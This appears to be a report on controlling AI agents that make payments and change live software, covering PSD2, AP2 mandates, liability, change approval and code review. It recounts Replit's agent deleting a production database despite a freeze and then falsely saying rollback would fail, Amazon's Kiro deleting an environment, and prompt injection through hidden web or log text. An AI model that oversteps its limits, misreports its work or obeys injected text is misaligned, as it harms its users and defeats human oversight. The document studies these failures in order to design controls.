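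The same directive determines who bears the loss from a payment the customer did not authorise. The bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. If her card was lost or stolen, she may have to bear up to 50 euros (35 pounds in Britain) of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. But if the bank did not require strong authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently, which gives banks a financial reason to require it. A seller that does not support the authentication must compensate the customer's bank. A bank cannot win a dispute simply by showing that someone used the right codes, because under PSD2 this does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

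### Where an agent breaks the sequence

Suppose the customer asks an agent on Monday morning to buy a flight to Lisbon when the price falls. At three on Tuesday morning, the agent finds a ticket for 372 euros. Dynamic linking requires her to see the amount and the payee, but she is asleep, and she couldn't have seen them on Monday because nobody knew them yet. If the agent waits, she may lose the fare. The agent could pay without her if it had her password and access to the codes on her phone, but then anyone who took control of it would have both factors.

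The existing exceptions fit this case poorly. Banks can skip authentication for payees the customer has listed as trusted, but this works only if she listed the right airline. When a seller collects a payment under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, the customer needs to authenticate only the agreement. But this customer has no agreement with the airline, and the agent acts for her, not the seller. A hotel can reserve a fixed amount on a guest's card before the final bill is known, but the guest has to know which hotel.

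PSD2, which dates from 2015, still applies, although EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025. PSD2 does not mention AI agents, so it is unsettled whether a customer's signature on Monday can count as strong authentication for a payment an agent makes on Tuesday. A literal reading suggests it can't, at least when the customer has approved only a maximum price and a choice of sellers.

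### Signing a mandate

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money how much the agent may pay and to whom. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact order.

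If the customer will be absent, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the customer's request.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows her the terms. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the terms.
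3. The agent shops. When it has chosen a flight, the airline sends it a signed description of the order, including the price.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. The open mandates specify this key, so another agent cannot use them.
5. The credential provider, such as the customer's digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against her limits. It then releases a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
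6. The airline checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Both send back signed receipts.

The payment network can also check the payment mandate, and the bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment or ask the customer to confirm it.

When the customer is present, she signs the closed mandates herself. Her signature covers the amount and the payee, as in dynamic linking, and also the goods. When she is absent, she signs only the limits, and the agent signs the purchase.

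AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. All the checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, so a persuasive message cannot make the wallet accept 419 euros when the limit is 400. But the agent drafts the terms that the customer signs. If it misunderstood her and she only skims the screen, her signature authorizes terms she did not intend.

The protocol also lets one company play several or all of the roles. In one version, the agent's provider signs the mandate with its own key after the customer consents. The airline can then verify only that the provider vouches for her consent. This may be good enough for a cheap flight, but it gives up much of the segregation of duties that separate roles could provide.

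Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification for a similar scheme, which Mastercard developed with Google. It builds a chain of three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs | What it establishes | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The customer's card and the key on her device belong together | One year |
| 2 | The customer | The limits, and which agent may act within them | 24 hours to 30 days |
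| 3 | The agent | The final purchase | Five minutes |

The third layer has two parts, one showing the payment network the payment details and the other showing the seller the order. Both can check the signatures to trace the purchase back through the agent and the customer to the credential provider. If the customer confirms the final purchase herself, there is no third layer. She instead signs the exact values in the second layer, which lasts about 15 minutes.

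Mastercard distinguishes between limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the seller, and descriptive details, such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. If a customer asked for blue shoes in size 38, the network could therefore confirm that the agent stayed within her budget without checking the colour or size of the shoes.

### Flights under 400 euros for 48 hours

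Suppose the customer signs a mandate at nine on Monday morning for one ticket to Lisbon on Friday. It allows the agent to pay one of two named airlines up to 400 euros, and it expires at nine on Wednesday morning. The agent might then attempt either of the following purchases:

| Check | 372 euros on Tuesday at 03:00 | 389 euros plus 30 for a bag on Tuesday at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The signatures are valid | Yes | Yes |
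| The mandate has not expired | Yes | Yes |
| The airline is on the list | Yes | Yes |
| The total is within 400 euros | Yes | No, it is 419 euros |
| Result | The wallet releases a token | The wallet refuses and returns an error |

The second purchase fails even if the customer would have paid the extra 19 euros. The agent can look for another flight or ask her to approve this one. An attempt to buy a 350-euro ticket at ten on Wednesday would also fail, because the mandate would have expired an hour earlier.

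The destination is harder to check than the price. AP2 defines two limits on what the agent may buy: a list of permitted sellers and a list of identifiers for acceptable items. Item identifiers work well for shoes, which have product codes. For the flight, the agent could list the codes of particular departures, but "any flight to Lisbon on Friday" would need a new type of limit. AP2 lets firms define one, but every airline and wallet that checks it would have to support it, because systems must treat a limit they do not recognise as failed. If the agent left out the item limit, a 372 euro ticket to Milan would pass every check in the table. An airline that is unsure what the customer wanted can require her to return and confirm.

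The same difficulty arises with Visa's agent payment service. A sample request in Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Intelligent Commerce* is for a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, with a carry-on and a checked bag, for at most $350. Only the price limit can be checked by comparing two numbers.

The total also needs a limit, since an agent could buy two tickets at 372 euros each without exceeding a 400-euro limit on either. AP2 prohibits the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the seller or wallet rejected the first attempt, but the customer would depend on the agent's software to follow that rule. Wallets and payment networks may reject the second purchase, but the specification does not require them to. Requiring it would be safer, for the same reason that a broker's customer cannot control its own credit threshold.

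For mandates that cover several purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a total budget, which somebody has to track. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the budget and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared service where payment companies could register and look up customers' instructions to their agents.

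Someone could also easily set the budget wrongly. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so 400 euros is 40000, but its example budget is 1000.00, apparently in whole dollars. A developer who copied 40000 into the budget field could authorise 40,000 euros in total. The Citigroup trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar value into a field for index units.

### Cancelling a mandate

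The customer might decide on Monday evening to take the train instead. PSD2 lets her withdraw consent until a payment becomes irrevocable, but her signature on the mandate stays valid until Wednesday. The purchase will still pass the checks unless her cancellation reaches the wallet or the network.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and advises that shopping agents offer customers a way to manage active mandates. Managing mandates through other trusted surfaces is outside the specification's scope. In Visa's system, according to a Bank of America guide for developers, the agent can send a request to cancel a purchase instruction. This is fine for a change of travel plans, but less reassuring if the customer is cancelling because the agent has malfunctioned or a criminal has taken control of it.

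The customer needs a way to cancel the agent's access without going through the agent, such as a button in her bank's app. Visa provides agent-specific payment tokens, which should allow that access to be disabled without cancelling the card. The button would have to work at night too, because the agent may be buying then.

### What a mandate cannot prove

After a purchase, the signed mandates and receipts can show what the customer allowed, what the agent ordered and which checks the purchase passed, but not that the agent chose well. Suppose the agent buys a ticket for 395 euros when an equally good flight costs 280. The purchase is within the limit, but the customer has overpaid by 115 euros. In general, if the limit is *M* and the best suitable offer costs *p*, she can overpay by up to *M* − *p*, or lose up to *M* if the ticket is useless to her.

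An agent may choose badly through its own error or because somebody manipulated it. A seller could put hidden text on its website telling agents that the cheaper flights have sold out. This is called prompt injection, and the mandate does not detect it if the resulting purchase stays within the limits. A seller that overcharged 10,000 customers by 50 euros each in this way could make an extra 500,000 euros without exceeding any mandate. Each customer would see an ordinary purchase, so someone would have to compare many purchases to find the pattern.

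A seller that learns the limit could raise the price to just below it. AP2 reduces this risk by putting the limit in the payment mandate, which the seller does not normally need to see. But a seller that processes its own payments might see the mandate, and an agent might reveal the limit while negotiating.

Narrower mandates reduce these losses. With a limit of 300 euros, the agent could have overpaid by at most 20 euros, but it might have found no flight. Narrow mandates with short lifetimes also require the customer to sign more often, so approval fatigue can return even though the mandate was meant to spare her from approving each purchase.

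It is also hard to find out later why the agent chose a particular flight. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the difference between the evidence needed to justify delegated authority and the evidence a firm has kept. Han studied lending agents, but the problem applies to shopping agents too. Under PSD2 a customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. By the time she does, the agent's provider may have updated the underlying model, in which case nobody can rerun the decision.

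Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authorisation whenever its model or other important parts change. Such changes are rare within a 48-hour mandate, but AP2 also allows recurring mandates, and an agent could change several times over the twelve monthly payments in AP2's example.

### Who bears the loss

Payment law mainly asks whether the customer authorised the payment, and not whether it was a good purchase. The likely results are:

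| What happened | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief paid without any mandate | The bank, apart from a small share that the customer may bear | Mostly the card issuer or bank, if the customer reports it promptly |
| The agent exceeded the mandate and the payment still went through | Probably the bank | Disputed, and possibly the customer |
| The agent chose badly within the mandate | The customer, unless the seller or the agent's provider compensates her | The same |
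| Someone manipulated the agent within the mandate | Probably the customer, but disputed | Probably the customer, but disputed |

American law is least favourable to the customer when the agent exceeds its authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, generally protects customers from unauthorised transfers. But under its official commentary, a customer who gives another person access to her account is fully liable for transfers that exceed the authority she gave, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The commentary was plainly written for people such as relatives and co-workers. Software is not a person, but the company that runs the agent might count as one under this rule.

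Federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars. Use does not count as unauthorised if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning that the customer's conduct reasonably led others to believe that person had permission. A signed mandate could help the customer show that an agent lacked this authority. If the card issuer has received a mandate with a limit of 400 dollars, it cannot easily argue that the agent appeared to have authority to spend 419.

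In Europe, the mandate helps the customer if the agent exceeds it, and otherwise helps the bank. PSD2 does let customers reclaim some authorised payments made through a seller if they did not agree to an exact amount. They must ask within eight weeks, and the amount must be more than they could reasonably have expected. A customer who signed a limit of 400 euros would struggle to show that she didn't expect to pay 395.

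The ticket to Milan is a harder case. The customer consented to a flight to Lisbon, so she could say she never authorised this payment. The bank could reply that it enforced every limit it received. The outcome might depend on whether the destination was in the mandate or only in her conversation with the agent. She also couldn't rely on the 14-day right to withdraw that online shoppers in the EU and Britain have for many purchases, because it doesn't cover airline tickets.

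Banks in Britain must refund up to 85,000 pounds to many customers whom criminals deceive into making a bank transfer. The scheme does not cover card payments, and it is unclear whether deceiving a customer's AI agent counts as deceiving the customer.

The agent's provider could be responsible under its contract with the customer, although the contract may exclude this. If the provider initiates transfers directly from customers' bank accounts, it may need authorisation as a payment initiation service, which would bring it under PSD2's liability rules. Providers that only pass card details to a seller may fall outside those rules.

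The mandate schemes do not settle these disputes. In Mastercard's announcement of its scheme, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises an audit trail that all parties can use to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". But Mastercard's specification does not cover dispute resolution or compliance with PSD2, and AP2 also leaves disputes to others. A good record will shorten arguments about what the customer signed, but a legislator, court or card network still has to decide who pays when an agent stays within its limits and buys the wrong thing.

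### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, published in July, describes five roles for people as AI systems become more autonomous:

- As an operator, the person uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise the terms of an account.
- As a collaborator, the person plans and acts together with the AI.
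- As a consultant, the person gives guidance while the AI leads, for example by building a plan to switch accounts.
- As an approver, the person authorises important steps that the AI has prepared.
- As an observer, the person monitors an AI that acts continuously within limits agreed in advance.

A customer acts as an approver when confirming the final choice of flight, but becomes an observer after signing a mandate that lets the agent buy unattended. As people move towards the observer's role, Mills expects consent to become "more continuous and conditional" and warns that accountability and redress become harder. According to the review, full autonomy seems unlikely to suit either the present regulatory framework or the British public.

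The survey for the review found that one in five British adults were open to AI making decisions for them. According to Mastercard, only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. In the British survey, demand was strongest for complex or high-stakes choices such as debt advice, pensions and investments. A mandate is least useful for these choices, because a limit on the amount is little help in judging whether a pension is suitable.

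About 26 per cent of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realised that formal routes to compensation would not apply. The first of the review's seven recommendations, that the FCA secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates, is therefore relevant to agent payments. Two others are that the FCA lay the foundations for "agentic finance", and that it monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules accordingly. The remaining four are to coordinate oversight across the financial system, expand the FCA's AI Lab, adopt AI tools for supervision, and develop a public-interest service that helps people manage their money.

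Mills thinks the overall regulatory framework is sound and sees no need to rush to write rules. Respondents to the review mainly wanted clarity about how existing rules apply. The recommendations do not change the law, and the FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt them. Until the FCA or Parliament acts, British payments must still follow authentication rules written for a customer who is present.

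The review expects firms to automate tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to those that are valuable or important to the customer. A cheap airline ticket is routine but often non-refundable, so a bank following this approach would have to decide whether to ask the customer to approve the purchase.

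## Approving changes to live computer systems

A shopping mandate can limit what an agent spends, but a change to a company's live software has no price to check against a limit. Altering one line might correct a spelling mistake or stop every customer from paying. Companies therefore use a process called change management, which usually includes approval by a person. Banks and publicly traded companies also have a legal reason to do this. AI agents can now propose and make changes, and can also approve them if somebody gives them the necessary access.

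### From request to record

Suppose a bank wants to charge its late fee after five days instead of three. Someone files a request that states the purpose of the change, its timing and the expected result. A programmer writes the new code and tests it in a separate copy of the system, where mistakes don't affect customers. An approver who did not write the code decides whether it can go ahead. Staff then release it to production, the live system that customers use, and watch for faults. If the fees come out wrong, they restore the earlier version. The record lists who did each step and when.

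Testing and approval catch different mistakes. A test may show that the code charges a fee twice, while an approver may know that another team is moving the same database that night. A release can also fail when the code is sound, as happened at Knight Capital when a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers.

Change management covers more than code. The FCA's *Implementing technology change*, a 2021 review of financial firms, defines a change as any addition, modification or removal that could affect computer services. An agent that raises a memory limit to end an outage is therefore making a change. Firms usually treat urgent repairs as emergency changes and approve them faster. An agent on duty at night would probably make many of its changes under these looser rules.

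### Why auditors and regulators care

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers of public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also examines the controls, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees public companies' auditors.

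Section 404 does not mention software, but companies use software to produce their accounts. A programmer who could change the revenue program without anyone else's involvement might make it count next quarter's sales early, and every report that drew on it would contain the same false figure. Auditors therefore want to know who can change such a system. *IT Controls to Consider*, a guide from the software vendor TIBCO, describes the usual aim, which is for authorised staff to request, approve, test and validate each change before it reaches production. An auditor can ask for evidence of each step for a sample of the year's changes, then compare the list of user accounts that can write code with the list of those that can install it.

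If an agent's account is on both lists, the company may have a weakness in its controls even if every figure in its financial statements is right. Auditors assess whether the controls would prevent or detect a serious error, and one year without an error does not prove that they would.

The European Union is more explicit about who approves changes. Article 17 of its Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which adds detail to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to all changes that financial firms make to software, hardware or security settings. Firms must ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. They must also plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one, and must assess and approve any emergency change after making it.

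The word "functions" could make Article 17 stricter than ordinary segregation of duties. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes that principle as approval by someone other than the author. (DORA here is DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme at Google, not the EU act with the same initials.) Two programmers on one team who approve each other's work meet this description, but it is less clear whether they meet Article 17, because both belong to the function that implements changes.

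Articles 20 and 21 of the regulation require every staff member to have a unique identity, and the firm must be able to tell at all times which user performed an action. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the firm can't easily tell which of them acted, because the log shows the engineer's name either way. Nobody should have more access than their work requires, or a combination of rights that would let them get round the controls. Firms must also update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for critical systems. Those intervals are long for an agent, which could use an unnecessary right on its first day.

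### What approval boards achieved before agents

Many firms rely on a change advisory board to assess, authorise and schedule their riskiest changes. The FCA analysed more than a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still led to incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes.

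The FCA suggested that many boards might act more like flight controllers, deciding when a change can go ahead rather than assessing whether it is sound. The higher failure rate of changes sent to boards does not show this, because firms send them the changes that are hardest to get right. The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because the FCA's figures don't show whether the rejected changes would have failed. Suppose a board considers 1,000 changes and rejects 100, and 3.8 per cent of the other 900, about 34, cause incidents. The board prevented about three quarters of the incidents if all 100 rejected changes would have caused one, but if all 100 would have worked, it prevented none and held up useful work.

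A board that rejects nothing may still prevent bad changes, because engineers who expect hard questions may test more carefully or withdraw weak proposals. A low rejection rate can therefore result from good preparation as well as from rubber-stamping. To tell which, a firm could count the proposals that engineers amended or withdrew before the meeting, or plant errors in proposals and see whether the board catches them.

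DORA was more critical of boards in its 2019 survey of people who work in software. Approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance, and DORA found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. The survey covered far more organisations than the FCA's review, but respondents reported their own performance. Organisations with fragile systems may also be more likely to set up boards. If so, an organisation could have as many failures as others even though its board prevented many. A firm could get better evidence by randomly assigning comparable changes to review by a board or by a colleague and counting the incidents that followed.

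The size of a change may matter more than who approves it. In the FCA's sample, firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, and participants in its workshops said major changes failed partly because they were hard to break up. Emergency changes, which are approved faster, led to new incidents only 1.5 per cent of the time, although firms may have attributed some of the resulting problems to the incident they were already fixing. However, firms that used more DevOps methods, which bring programmers and operations staff together to release software faster, had slightly more failures. These correlations come from a small sample.

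Some firms had already begun to approve changes without a meeting. In the talk *Automated Change Management*, Paul (2022), an executive director at the bank Morgan Stanley, describes a system that uses data from the development process to assess a change's risk and approve it automatically. In such a system, people decide what evidence a change needs, and software checks for it.

### Replit's agent and the live database

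In July 2025 an agent deleted a customer's production database at Replit, whose software builds and runs programs from plain-English descriptions. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, described the episode in posts on X. He had been building an application for about nine days, and the database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

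After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

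The public account comes from the two men's posts, which provide much less evidence than the court's findings on Citibank. But they agree that the agent could delete live data while doing development work. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and no software enforced it. If the agent had used a database account without permission to delete data, the command would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions.

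Lemkin was also working alone, so no second person had to approve anything. Many people who build software this way have no colleague to ask, and most will not know how to restrict a database account, so they depend on the platform's default settings. They also need recovery information from the platform rather than the agent, because a customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

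### The Amazon outages

Press reports also linked AI tools to outages at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its online shop. These reports rely largely on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (GeekWire, *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*). The interruption lasted 13 hours.

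Amazon replied in February 2026 that user error, not AI, had caused the event. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that the same mistake could have been made with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it.

Both accounts may be true. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, Kiro normally needed two people's approval to push a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If so, Amazon's permissions did not enforce its approval rule. Amazon has a point that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But most engineers would probably hesitate to delete a live system to repair it, so an excessive permission can be harmless for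 years and become dangerous when an agent receives it. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production.

The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

In March 2026 Amazon's online store was down for about six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. An internal document for a meeting about the outages named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times.

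Amazon answered that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. On this account, the engineer made the decision but trusted the tool's advice, so requiring the same engineer to click an approval button would have added nothing.

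Sources also disagree about what Amazon changed afterwards. The Financial Times, in an article reposted by SoylentNews, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule in a statement of its own, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, also reports the denial. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider article based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before release.

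These reports do not necessarily contradict the denial, because Amazon denied only new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial would not cover a rule that applied to everyone who changed a critical system. In its two statements, Amazon confirms adding only one approval rule, the peer review that followed the December outage.

Senior sign-off might have helped with the wiki, since an experienced engineer is more likely to know that a page is out of date. But a rule for AI-assisted changes alone is hard to apply when most engineers use AI for something, and the rule gives them a reason not to mention using it. Engineers also have less reason to question what AI suggests if their employer rewards them for using it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon has revised its role guidelines to emphasise results for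 customers over how much AI its engineers use.

### Permissions that follow the action

In both the Replit deletion and the December outage, an agent had access it did not need. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how to restrict such access for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken full control of the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a log it reads, so every limit must hold without the agent's cooperation. The paper reports no measurements, so it shows how the controls could fit together but not how many bad changes they would stop.

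Each agent has its own identity. When it works for an engineer, it can do only what both of them have permission to do. An agent that can only restart programs cannot delete an environment, even if the engineer's role has too much access and allows it. The log records both identities, and the firm can disable the agent without locking the engineer out.

The action and the environment then determine what the agent can do. In the table below, "staging" means a close copy of production used for final tests.

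| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal and puts it into effect |
| Act on a running system | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | After approval |
| Delete | After approval | After approval | Never |

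Under this scheme, neither Replit's agent nor Kiro could have deleted anything in production, but the scheme works only if the environments really are separate. If a development program uses the production database, as Lemkin's did, the agent may appear to be working in development while its commands take effect in production. The scheme would not have helped with the outdated wiki either, because reading a page and giving advice count as observing, which needs no approval in any environment.

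The paper's sample rules also cover only some actions. One prevents agents from deleting workloads, the programs that Kubernetes runs, but not from erasing database records, because those commands go to the database, not to Kubernetes. A firm would need to route database commands through the same controls.

### What the approver sees and agrees to

If an action needs approval, a gateway between the agent and the systems it manages holds the request for an engineer to review. The engineer sees who asked for the change, the agent's reason, the exact command, and the result of a trial run, which shows what the command would change without making the change.

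Suppose the agent says it wants to free capacity, but the trial run shows that the change would cut the running copies of the checkout program from 12 to zero, so customers could no longer pay. The engineer can reject the change without judging whether the agent's explanation is honest. At Citibank, the total about to leave the bank would have provided the same kind of independent check.

Each approval covers one command with its exact values, and it expires. The gateway computes a short code, called a hash, from the command, and changing any part of the command changes the hash. The agent therefore cannot use permission to restart one program to restart another, or save that permission for next week. These approvals are much narrower than those in CodeBuddy that last for a session or a whole project.

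The hash fixes the command but not the state of the system, which can change between approval and execution. Suppose an engineer approves a command to delete all accounts that nobody has used for two years, after a trial run finds 12 of them. Before the command runs, another job accidentally erases the dates of recent logins, and the same command now deletes 4,000 accounts. A short expiry on the approval makes this less likely. It would be safer to repeat the trial run immediately before execution and stop if the result has changed.

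A trial run also shows only direct effects. It can list the programs that a command would restart, but it may not reveal that they will all reconnect to one database at once and overload it.

An agent's actions can each look reasonable but cause harm together. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database. A circuit breaker stops the agent and escalates the problem to a person after repeated failures, or when the agent's changes do not improve the signal that triggered them. According to the paper, such loops are the most likely harm in practice because they do not require an attacker.

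### Staged release and rollback

Staged release limits the harm from a faulty change that every reviewer approved. In a canary deployment, a firm sends a small share of its traffic to the new version while the old one is still running, and raises that share as confidence grows. With automatic rollback, software returns all traffic to the old version if errors pass a set threshold, without waiting for a person to act.

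Suppose a shop takes 1,000 orders a minute and a new version of its software makes one order in ten fail. If the shop releases it to everyone and takes ten minutes to reverse it, 1,000 orders fail. If only 1 per cent of orders go to the new version during those ten minutes, about ten fail.

Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects a share *p* of orders, the chance that it shows up at least once in *n* orders is

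1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The new version handles 100 orders in ten minutes at 1 per cent of traffic. A fault that affects one order in ten will almost certainly appear in that time, but one that affects one in 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 orders, or five hours at the same share of traffic. If an agent releases a change every hour, these five-hour trials will overlap, making it hard to tell which change caused a failure. A firm can wait longer between releases or accept that more of the rare faults will reach everyone.

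The software must also measure the right thing. If the bank's new program charges a late fee of £50 instead of £5, every transaction may still go through without an error, so a check that only counts errors could miss the mistake. Someone has to think of comparing the average fee with last month's.

After a rollback, the bank would still have to refund the fees it had already charged. If a firm deletes data at noon and restores it from a midnight backup, it loses whatever customers entered in between. Firms can make deletion safer by hiding records first and erasing them only after, say, 30 days.

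A rollback is also a change and can go wrong. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed that firms should test their rollback plans thoroughly. Knight Capital's staff spread the fault by removing working code. Automatic rollback could do the same if it correctly detected a fault but reversed the wrong change.

### When one agent writes and another approves

Suppose Anna, an engineer at a European bank, has an agent that writes a change to how the bank calculates interest on savings. Her colleague Ben's agent approves it, and the record shows Anna's and Ben's names. Article 17 requires independent functions but does not expressly require the approver to be human. The bank could argue that it has complied if Ben works in a separate department, even though neither he nor Anna has read the change.

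The approval's independence depends largely on who controls Ben's agent. If Anna can edit its instructions or decide what information it receives, she can influence both the change and its approval. The bank can test for this by asking whether any one person could put a change into production using all the accounts and agents they control. If so, the bank has no segregation of duties, however many agents take part. An administrator who manages every agent might be able to put a change into production alone, even if Anna and Ben cannot.

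Separate control prevents one person from acting alone, but the agents can still make the same mistake, much as Citibank's three approvers did. If both agents use the same model, they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Different models can also make the same error if they use the same source. An approving agent that consulted Amazon's outdated wiki, for example, might well have agreed with the bad advice.

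Ben's agent is more useful if it works from different information. It could calculate the interest on 100 sample accounts from the bank's published savings terms, without looking at Anna's code, and compare its results with the new program's. The bank could also test Ben's agent with planted errors, including ones that Anna's agent is prone to make.

Someone must still be responsible for the approval. Ben can take that responsibility only if he knows what his agent checks, can change its rules and has time to investigate what it rejects. An auditor would also want to know who can alter the agent. The agent is itself a live system, so replacing its model or rewriting its instructions is a change under Article 17 and needs independent approval. The bank could have a person approve those changes, since they would be far fewer than the changes the agent reviews.

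## Code review when agents write most of the code

Most software teams review code before the release approval stage. A programmer who has finished a change opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the team's shared code and shows the lines added and removed. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections if necessary, and approves it. Code review can go only as fast as people read, and agents now write code much faster than that.

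### What a second reader is for

Reviewers look for bugs, but most of the issues they raise are about maintainability, or how easily the next programmer can understand and change the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that also links wider participation in reviews to fewer defects after release, and finds that larger changes get a smaller proportion of useful comments.

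Review also spreads knowledge, because once a colleague has read a change, at least two people know how it works. This matters when the author is on holiday or has left the company. Like maker-checker in a bank, review makes sabotage harder, because a programmer who wants to insert a back door (a hidden way into the system) has to get it past a colleague or recruit one.

Some standards make code review compulsory. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) requires companies that handle payment card data to review custom software before release. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the rule for manual reviews, which requires reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and review techniques. Management must also review and approve the change before release. According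 to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can include anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

The rule applies only if a company reviews code manually. A company that reviews all its code with software must still meet the general duty to review, but this rule does not require it to involve a second person or a manager. Stanford University IT's *Custom application code change reviews policy*, which follows an older version of the standard, likewise lets staff review code manually or automatically. The standard's own explanation of the general duty does not fully fit this exemption, because it recommends formal review and sign-off by management for reviews of any kind, as WithPCI shows.

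SLSA, a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering, has stricter requirements for human review. Level 4, the highest level for source code in SLSA's *Source*, requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch, a version of the code that nobody may alter freely. This is meant to guarantee that no one can change the software alone. The lower levels deal with recording and enforcing technical controls, so an organisation can attest that it follows SLSA at those levels without two-party review.

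### How much code agents write

Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, and Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. Both companies sell AI models and measured themselves. The figures are only roughly comparable because one covers new code and the other covers merged code.

Agents ported the 535,496 lines of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days while one engineer supervised. At an assumed pace of 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours, or 223 eight-hour working days, to read that much code. The engineer therefore could not have reviewed it in the usual sense in those 11 days.

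### A company that set out to double its output

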